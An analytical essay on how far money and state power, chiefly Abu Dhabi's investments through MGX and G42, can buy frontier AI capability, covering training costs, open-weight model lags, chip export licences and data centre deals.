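# How readily money and state power buy frontier AI capability

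## What it means to buy AI capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, most of them American, make such models, and wealthy states and investors are spending very large sums to obtain what those companies have. One such buyer is Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its investment firm MGX owns parts of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). The emirate's AI conglomerate G42 launched MGX in 2024 with Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX.

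Abu Dhabi nevertheless has no frontier model of its own. Its strongest model is K2 Horizon, which the emirate's AI university, MBZUAI, released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives it 31 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis changed its method that autumn, so the 31 may not be fully comparable with the other two scores.

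A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The biggest version of K2 Horizon has 375 billion of them, according to *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), an announcement from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. In training, developers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both take compute, the computing power that comes mainly from specialised chips. A training run uses a great deal of compute and then ends, while inference uses some for every answer. K2 Horizon activates only 23 billion weights at a time, which reduces the compute needed for each answer, but the chips still have to hold the whole file.

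Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without asking its maker. Many developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell answers through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on somebody else's machines. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes API-only models such as Claude and GPT from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The makers of open-source models, such as K2 Horizon, also publish the training data and code so that others can repeat the work.

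### Turning one resource into another

A state can try to turn money or legal authority into AI, and then try to turn that AI into influence, for example over a foreign market or on a battlefield. These are separate steps, and convertibility, the ease with which one resource becomes another, may be high for one and low for the other.

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin explained why political scientists' frequent comparison of power with money is misleading. The owner of an oil field can easily turn it into a factory, since both have a price. The owner of a nuclear deterrent will struggle to turn it into leadership of the Third World, because no common currency connects the two. Baldwin's later survey, *Power and International Relations*, uses the word fungibility for how easily a power resource that works in one area also works in others, and treats money in a market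 economy as the model case. Much of the Gulf's wealth came from oil. It is less obvious whether a frontier model can be bought like a factory or, like leadership of the Third World, has no price.

Baldwin's *Money and Power* (1971) treats money as a resource that somebody possesses and purchasing power as a relation in which one person gets another to sell. Purchasing power has a scope, meaning the things on sale, and a domain, meaning the people who will sell them. Atomic bombs lie outside the scope of most people's money, and an American quarter is no use in a French vending machine. In AI, Semafor reported that Anthropic at first ruled out money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds and later took it. While Anthropic was refusing, the Gulf had the money but lacked a willing seller.

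Some theorists, including Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, have held that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Baldwin replies in the survey that a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than a poor person's, and that the rich can buy more things only because they have more dollars. That seems right for goods that come in any quantity, but some AI purchases are worth little below a certain size. For example, half the compute of a frontier training run yields a complete model that trails the frontier.

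Baldwin also considers why states that look powerful so often fail to get their way. They may use their resources badly, or their resources may not suit the task. Either explanation could fit Abu Dhabi. The emirate may have had the right resources but spent them late or on the wrong things, or progress may at some point be limited by the practical skill of a few research teams rather than by money.

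Another possibility is that Abu Dhabi had a different goal. Baldwin notes that an architect's materials may be enough for a birdhouse but not for a cathedral, so it helps to ask first what the emirate was trying to build. Its Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models, and WAM's *UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities* (2026) quotes the institute's chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, presenting them as evidence that advanced AI does not require vast computing resources. One of them, Falcon-Emirati, scored 84.83% on a test of Emirati dialect, heritage and poetry, ahead of the other open Arabic and multilingual models in the comparison. This may be enough for a ministry that wants to answer citizens in their own dialect, but it is not enough for a buyer that needs the strongest model available.

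Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of political influence in New Haven, Connecticut, gives the wider reason to care about convertibility. Before 1840 a tiny patrician elite had the wealth, education, social standing and public offices. Dahl called such inequalities cumulative, because a person far ahead in one resource was usually ahead in almost every other. Industry then enriched men who lacked the patricians' standing, and later a group of politicians from immigrant families won office because voters liked them. New Haven remained unequal, and in 1957 its fifty largest property owners held nearly a third of the city's assessed real estate. But the inequalities had become what Dahl called dispersed, with different people ahead in different resources, and the business elite had only limited direct influence on the city government's decisions.

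In the survey, Baldwin recounts an objection from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued that Dahl looked only at who won open decisions and so missed the people who keep an issue off the agenda.

The same distinction applies to AI. If wealth easily buys frontier capability, the people and states that were rich before AI will have that too, and the inequalities will accumulate. If wealth buys little of it, the laboratories and the governments with authority over them will have something the old rich lack, roughly as New Haven's first industrialists did. The critics' objection also applies, because it is easy to identify who owns which model but much harder to see what a large shareholder can quietly prevent.

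Michael Walzer's *Money and commodities (excerpt from spheres of justice)* asks what money can buy and how it is distributed, in that order, because nobody can judge the distribution of money without knowing what it can buy. *Spheres of Justice*, the 1983 book it comes from, calls a good dominant when those who have it can command a wide range of other goods, and argues that societies rightly block some exchanges, such as the sale of votes or verdicts. Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, objected that Walzer relies too heavily on whether a good exchanges for money, and gave a different account of why some sales are wrong. The two disagree about what money ought to buy. Whether it can buy frontier AI at all is a factual question, and banning the sale would be pointless if it could not happen.

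### What the buyer ends up with

A buyer of "AI" may come away with any of five quite different things. In order of the control they bring, starting with the least, they are:

1. A financial share in a laboratory, which is a claim on its future profits and a thing to resell. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, MGX had an unrealised gain of roughly $20 billion at the first day's close, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). The price fell about 8.5% the next day. Buying ordinary shares does not entitle the holder to a copy of the weights.

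2. Use of a model, usually through an API. The customer gets the answers and the developer keeps everything else, including the ability to change the model or close the account. A buyer can do a great deal on these terms. Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion plan to become the first "AI-native" government by the end of 2027 could in principle run largely on rented models. Eric Xing, MBZUAI's president, thinks use is too little, and told WAM that progress depends on being able to examine and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API".

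3. The site where a model runs. G42 is working with OpenAI, Nvidia and others on a one-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of the Stargate project. A state with such a site on its soil has jurisdiction over the building and its power supply, which gives it something to bargain with. If foreign companies own the chips and hold the weights, though, its position is close to a landlord's.

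4. Control of the weights and of enough chips to run them. The holder can operate the model, adapt it and keep it running after a quarrel with the maker. Open-weight models have made the weights the easy part, at least below the frontier.

5. The ability to make the next model. This takes compute for training, data, and know-how, the practical skill of a research team that nobody has written down and nobody can ship. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, with staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, has this ability at the level of K2 Horizon, which it designed to compete with the leading open-weight models.

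"Frontier capability" can mean using, controlling or producing frontier models, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. Owning shares in an AI company or hosting a data center does not by itself provide any of the three. They are ordered by how much control the buyer has, not by the quality of the model. A customer who rents Claude Fable 5.2 has a far better model than a ministry that runs K2 Horizon on its own chips, but Anthropic can cut off the customer, and nobody can cut off the ministry in the same way.

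### Price, delay, ceiling and security

Baldwin's *Money and Power* describes the liquidity of a resource in terms of time, scope and domain. Money is the most liquid resource because it buys more kinds of things, from more people, more quickly. Adapting this idea gives four measures for comparing the ways of buying AI.

Price is what the buyer pays, including any ongoing payments needed to keep what it bought. Delay consists of the wait between payment and delivery, and the lag, which is how many months the buyer's best model then trails the best in existence. A channel's ceiling is the strongest of the five holdings it can deliver at any price. For example, the ceiling of an API subscription is use, no matter how much the buyer spends.

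Baldwin's list does not include security against withdrawal, because an ordinary purchase is final. In AI, the supplier or a host state, meaning a state with legal authority over a frontier laboratory or a critical supplier, can cut off much of what money buys even after the sale. Chinese laboratories had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, had pushed back its release schedule as a result. By contrast, a developer cannot recall model weights that a buyer has already downloaded.

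All four measures have to account for a moving frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with the dates when proprietary models reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Those lags hold only while developers keep releasing newer open-weight models, and a buyer who keeps using the same model falls further behind with each frontier release. For example, the institute at Abu Dhabi's MBZUAI released K2-V2 in December 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2* now lists it as deprecated and recommends K2 Horizon, which came out nine months later.

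The five holdings age differently. Rented use stays current as long as the developer keeps selling its newest model to that customer. A site lasts, but the chips inside it become outdated. Only the ability to make the next model lets an owner replace an outdated model itself, and the owner still has to pay for each new training run.

Whenever a laboratory issues new shares to pay for compute, an investor has to buy more to keep its percentage stake. By November 2026 MGX had made five follow-on investments in OpenAI alone, according to Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. UAE funds have also discussed putting up to $10 billion more into the company, according to Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*. OpenAI was asking for a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, which would raise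 the price of one per cent of the company from about $8.5 billion to around $14 billion.

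## The cost of reaching the frontier and of following behind it

A buyer who wants to produce frontier models, and not just own part of a company that does, has to pay for the whole development process. The best-known expense is the final training run, which produces the weights that a company releases. Months of experiments come before that run, and all of this work needs staff, chips, buildings and electricity.

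### The bill for one model

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. At that rate, the cost grows about eightyfold in five years, and they expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. For GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, chips and research staff were the biggest items, at tens of millions of dollars each. Other server parts accounted for 15% to 22% of the total, networking between servers for 9% to 13%, and electricity for only 2% to 6%.

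These figures include the chips' cost only for the part of their working life that a run uses up. A newcomer who wants to own the cluster has to pay for all of it upfront, which costs many times more, and then find other uses for the chips after the run.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on what smaller states can do about AI, still puts the growth in the cost of frontier AI at two to three and a half times a year, citing Cottier's group. But the trend has become less regular since 2024. Each early GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025). On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less compute than its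 predecessor, GPT-4.5, in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use about half its chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible", because it also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. By one estimate that Transformer cites, answering users' requests took 44% of OpenAI's compute.

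The experiments that precede a full training run are easy to overlook because they leave no product. Researchers test ideas on small models, discard most of them, and repeat the promising ones at larger scale. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a visit to Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. Its writer joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have the equivalent of a few thousand H100 chips to work with, and the Kimi researchers were shocked. The joke is not reliable evidence for that figure, but the gap in resources is real. The writer adds that Chinese laboratories, with fewer users to serve so far, can put a larger share of their compute into training. Comparing total chip counts therefore exaggerates how far behind they are on training compute.

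### Chips and methods

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Laboratories normally keep such figures secret, and public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods that reach the same capability with less compute, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years.

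A training run of 10^26 operations is a tenth the size of the one that, in You's view, OpenAI could not spare the chips for. Scaling down You's estimate suggests that the smaller run would need something like 20,000 chips for a few months. Older figures are consistent with this. Willison (2025) reproduced a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted about Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model of early 2025. According to the note, the company put the model's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic's first day of trading would have paid for several hundred runs at that cost.

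Data that Kaplan released to compare models helps explain why Abu Dhabi does not simply buy frontier capability. Kaplan set each model's pretraining loss beside its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, and a laboratory can usually lower it by using more compute. Models with almost the same loss had different scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, lists the results. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127 and 142.5, while o3, at 0.902, scored 149.

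GPT-4.5 suggests that buying more chips does not guarantee a more capable model. It was a very large pretrained model, and its loss was much better than o3's, at 0.876, but it scored only 137. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably judged it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The o-series models did better because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but a buyer who had spent everything on the larger pretraining run would have ended up with the weaker model.

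Pretraining has since become important again. OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. A METR researcher whom the post quotes attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to more efficient use of compute and not to the absolute quantity. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

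Kaplan's disclosure makes the final run look affordable and the rest of the project look harder. Money can buy chips, but buying them doesn't provide the methods that let Anthropic reach the frontier on fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic guards those methods. When METR studied the pace of the company's research, Anthropic blacked out parts of the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

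Compute is still important, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better methods come from experiments, which run on chips, so a laboratory with more compute tends to find more of them. There is also some room for doubt about the disclosure, since it covers only "most" models and a few could be much larger. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line, took around 10^27 operations, and Kaplan's general remark about high estimates does not settle that case. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he concedes that he cannot see their data. Other laboratories may still get more of their capability than Anthropic does by buying more chips.

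Governments that use training compute as a sign of dangerous capability have had the same difficulty as buyers. McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some strong models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold ten times lower.

### A formula for the lag

Simple arithmetic shows how far spending can reduce a buyer's lag. If a model's capability depends only on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training methods, then doubling the compute improves capability as much as doubling the efficiency.

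Four quantities are needed:

- s is the leader's compute divided by the buyer's, so s = 10 means that the buyer has a tenth as much.
- c is the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year.
- a is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year.
- d is how many years behind the leader's methods the buyer's methods are.

If the leader's effective compute today is E and has grown by a factor of c times a each year, L years ago it was E / (c a)^L. The buyer's effective compute today is E / (s a^d), smaller than the leader's by a factor of s because the buyer has fewer chips and by a further factor of a^d because its methods are d years old.

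The buyer's lag is the value of L at which these two amounts are equal:

(c a)^L = s a^d

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives

L = (ln s + d ln a) / ln(c a)

In the numerator, ln s represents the shortage of compute and d ln a represents the age of the methods. Both are divided by the speed at which the frontier moves.

If a leader's compute grows 2.5-fold and its methods become six times as efficient each year, a buyer with a tenth of the leader's compute and methods half a year old is (2.30 + 0.90) / 2.71 = 1.18 years behind, or about 14 months. If the buyer spends enough to match the leader's compute, the compute term falls from ln 10 = 2.30 to ln 1 = 0, and the lag falls to 0.90 / 2.71 = 0.33 years, or about 4 months. The spending removes about ten months of the lag, and the remaining four come from the buyer's older methods.

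The inputs are illustrative, and other values give other splits:

| Case | Months from compute | Months from methods | Total lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the compute, methods half a year old | 10.2 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Equal compute, methods half a year old | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A hundredth of the compute, methods half a year old | 20.4 | 4.0 | 24.4 |
| A tenth of the compute, methods a year old | 10.2 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
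| A tenth of the compute, methods half a year old, efficiency growing 36-fold a year | 6.1 | 4.8 | 10.9 |

Under the formula, a buyer can make up for old methods by outspending the leader, but the compute required rises quickly. Offsetting methods that are half a year old takes about 2.4 times the leader's compute (the square root of six). Methods a year old require six times as much, and methods two years old require thirty-six times. The buyer also has to keep buying compute. If it matches the leader's cluster once and then stops, a year later it has 40% of the leader's compute and its lag has doubled to 8 months, even if its methods have fallen no further behind.

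The last row of the table assumes that methods improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. The total lag shortens, and the part that money can remove shrinks from 10.2 months to 6.1. But the buyer is worse off, because each month of lag now corresponds to a larger gap in effective compute. It has a sixtieth of the leader's effective compute, compared with about a twenty-fourth in the first row.

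Something close to this seems to be happening. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the speedup to AI that helps with AI research. The formula's assumption of steady growth is therefore already doubtful.

The other assumptions are also questionable. Capability is not a single number determined by compute and efficiency. For example, smaller models with more reinforcement learning outperformed GPT-4.5. The age of a laboratory's methods depends partly on how many chips it has, because a laboratory with fewer chips runs fewer experiments and discovers less. Money does not always reduce s to 1, since the most advanced chips may need an export licence. Hiring the right people can lower d if they bring their know-how with them. I would not treat the difference between 14 months and 12 as meaningful.

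One outside estimate is close to the first row, partly by luck. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow it closely. The comparison is useful mainly because the formula has no term for following, which ChinaTalk thinks halves the gap.

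### Waiting

The cheapest way to reach a given level of capability is to wait until someone else has paid to reach it first. If methods become six times as efficient each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and under 3 × 10^24 the year after. New chips lower the cost further. The drawback is delay, because the frontier will have advanced by the time the cheaper version is available.

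Prices for using finished models have fallen in a similar way. Three years ago, processing a million tokens (the small units of text that models work with) on a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, found that the same quality now costs about $0.40, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, a fiftyfold fall, or about 3.7-fold a year. Mozilla credits much of the fall to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models, which forced the rest of the market to cut prices within a few months in 2024.

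Waiting became much more worthwhile once companies began to give away model weights, because the user of an open-weight model pays nothing for its training run, failed experiments or research staff.

Many open-weight developers are also followers, and one way they follow is distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheaper than learning the same behaviour from scratch, because somebody else has already paid for the trial and error that made the outputs good. However, distillation cannot begin until the stronger model is available to outsiders.

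In July 2026 thezvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to Moonshot's Kimi K3 but explained nowhere near all of its improvement. K3 was very large, with 2.8 trillion weights, and its size could account for much of the improvement. An unofficial first estimate put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. If distillation had suddenly become far more powerful, K3 should have landed above that line.

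ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A follower learns which efficiency gains work before it spends compute on them, and it can buy the same training environments or specialised datasets once they are cheaper. Information also spreads through researchers' blog posts, espionage and parties in San Francisco. On this account, stopping distillation completely would remove only some of the follower's advantage.

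A buyer can get within a few months of the frontier for much less money than the formula implies, because it can copy the leader's results. That saving ends once a laboratory takes the lead, because nobody has shown which of its ideas will fail, and it has to pay for the failures itself.

### How far behind the free models are

Raschka also worked out how far behind each open-weight model was on the day its weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The 93-day figure for early December includes the 29 days that had passed since then.

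Most other measurements show a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its previous figure, from October 2025, was three months and 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task, in human working time, a model can finish half the time. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but its estimate is slightly less favorable to open models than Epoch AI's.

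The measured gap depends more on the choice of test than on the choice of evaluator. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. Part of the reason is probably that developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. A buyer's own tasks are more like the private tests, since no developer has trained on them either.

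The gap is also larger in cybersecurity. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models*, its running collection of results, that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' cyber skills since 2023 and has always found closed models ahead. Its latest estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

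An average lag can hide a task that the follower cannot do at all. On 23 July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. One benchmark tests how far a model gets in exploiting 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on any of the vulnerabilities, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

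The evaluators also tested the models on a 32-step scenario in a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished them six or seven times in ten.

The evaluators switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so paying customers would get less from them than these figures show. K3's overall cyber score also rests on a single benchmark. Still, a ministry that wanted an AI to test its own defences in July 2026 would have found that the free model completed the job one time in ten. "A few months behind" is a poor description for that buyer, because it needs a model that finishes the job.

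### The models that outsiders cannot see

All of these gaps compare public models. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, the write-up of Epoch AI's figure, Edwards and Emberson (2026) warn that the leading laboratories do not always release their best models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Whenever one of them has a better model it has not released, the measured gap is too small.

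Kaplan's charts show that Anthropic was doing this. They include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the company had released none of them by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. OpenAI's chart also ends with an unreleased November model that is ahead of GPT-6.2.

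Raschka's 93 days therefore measures the lag behind the best public model. The lag behind the best model in existence is 93 days plus however long the leading laboratories have had a model that strong to themselves. Outsiders can't work out that extra time from public scores. METR got access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public risk report understated how fast the company was accelerating. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes internal models. With public models alone, a reader could still argue that progress had continued at its old rate apart from one jump.

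Followers cannot distil hidden models, because they cannot query them. ChinaTalk considers a case in which drafting behind American laboratories is worth about six months to Chinese ones, and the American laboratories start holding their models back for an extra six months. The Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap between the two sides may hardly change. Public scoreboards would show the gap closing, because the American models on them would be older.

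The hidden part of the lag matters to a buyer whose rival has the internal model, above all a state that worries about another state's cyber or military use of it, but not to a buyer who needs a model to answer citizens' letters. Laboratories can also use their unreleased models for AI research, so a private lead is useful to them even when they sell nothing from it.

### Running a model that somebody gave away

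Running a model with free weights still requires chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and even heavily compressed, to about half a byte per weight, its file is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, call for a machine with at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several such machines to serve real traffic. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips. Mozilla calls this open but not runnable by most of the people who hold the weights.

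Organizations with less hardware have to use weaker models. On the Artificial Analysis index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was only three points behind the leader. The best that fits on one server scored 52.6, ten points behind the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40, which is 23 points behind. For a small ministry or university department, the memory it can afford matters far more than the few months by which open models trail closed ones.

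The popular comparison between open and closed models also fails to distinguish renting an open model from running it on one's own hardware. The four-month lag and the low prices come from models that a hosting company runs on its own machines and sells by the token. A buyer that rents gets a strong model cheaply, but the host can withdraw it. AISI counts privacy among the advantages of running the model oneself, since no data goes back to its developer. The buyer then has to pay for the chips and for people to maintain them, handle security and install updates.

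This may be why large companies still pay for closed models. Business Standard reports from Mozilla's survey work that 73% of large enterprises have adopted closed AI and 57% use open models, and attributes the gap mostly to the work of deploying and managing a system. A wealthy state that can legally import 64 chips could run Kimi K3 on its own soil for a tiny fraction of what Abu Dhabi is spending on AI. It would then control a model that was about three months behind the public frontier at release, but to stay that close it would have to wait for Moonshot to release its next model for free.

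## Buying chips and data centres

A ministry can run a free model on 64 chips, but Abu Dhabi is building data centres for hundreds of thousands, enough to train frontier models as well as run them. G42 has begun work on Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster on the outskirts of the city that will need about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The emirate plans to add four more gigawatts later. To obtain and run the chips, Abu Dhabi needs capital, a share of the limited chip supply, an American export licence, land, electricity and a company that can operate the machines. Since war broke out with Iran in February 2026, it has also needed some protection against missiles.

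Capital has been the easiest of these to find. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the cost of the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, though $30 billion is the more common figure, and projects that it will be running in early 2028. At Epoch AI's price, five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. That is a large sum even for Abu Dhabi, but MGX's paper gain on Anthropic's first day of trading would have paid for half of the first gigawatt, and rent from a data centre helps to repay its lenders. Foreign companies also invest their own money. Microsoft expects to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and stresses that it raised none of that there.

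### Giving up Chinese suppliers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the rules to other countries, including the UAE, because officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). The Emirati company G42 was an obvious worry because it worked with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and held shares in ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

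During 2023 G42 negotiated with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. G42 agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). In December 2023 it announced that it was cutting ties with Huawei. In February 2024 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that its investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, a decision he called "not easy", according to AGBI (2024).

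Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The money went from the American supplier to the Emirati buyer, which suggests that G42 was not short of cash. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on cybersecurity, export controls and checks on who their customers are, which Microsoft says they developed in close consultation with both governments. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that the American government approved of the deal because it got Huawei out of the way.

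G42 may not have lost money by selling its Chinese shares, since a buyer paid for them, but it did lose bargaining power. After 2024 it could no longer credibly threaten to use a Chinese alternative. In May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, was still assuring an American audience that the UAE had no intention of turning to other systems, according to Ata, in *Al Otaiba*.

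### One chip in five

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments unveiled the five-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile site that G42 would build and several American companies would help operate.

According to leaks, the draft terms would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the country. Malay Mail (2025) added that the arrangement might last until 2030. People familiar with the talks told Hawkins and colleagues that G42 could end up with computing power equal to between 1 million and 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, or about four times what the Biden administration's rules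 would have allowed it.

For every chip that an Emirati company could buy, American companies could install four in the UAE. Governments were negotiating this ratio, so G42 could not increase its one-fifth share by offering a higher price, as buyers can in an ordinary shortage.

The US government later approved far fewer chips for G42 than the draft proposed. The approved quantities are easy to misread because official statements give them in "equivalents" of one chip or another. The table includes Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, which got approval on the same day as G42.

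| Date | Buyer | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Licensed |
| May 2025 | G42 | 100,000 advanced chips a year | Reported draft |
| May 2025 | American companies in the UAE | 400,000 advanced chips a year | Reported draft |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Licensed |
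| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |
| November 2025 | Humain | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | Licensed |

Microsoft's figure of 60,400 counts A100 equivalents, though press accounts have often repeated it as a number of chips. The A100 dates from 2020, and one GB300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does the work of many A100s. Microsoft was shipping GB300s, so far fewer than 60,400 chips arrived. The 35,000 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* are GB300 equivalents, so G42's approval is much larger than Microsoft's despite the lower figure. G42's approval is still only about a third of one year's share under the draft.

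The Times of Israel reported in May 2025 that the first phase of Stargate UAE would probably hold 100,000 Nvidia chips. If that phase draws the planned 200 megawatts, each chip uses about two kilowatts, including its share of the site's other power use. On that basis, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, which is about a third of the first phase and 7% of the full gigawatt.

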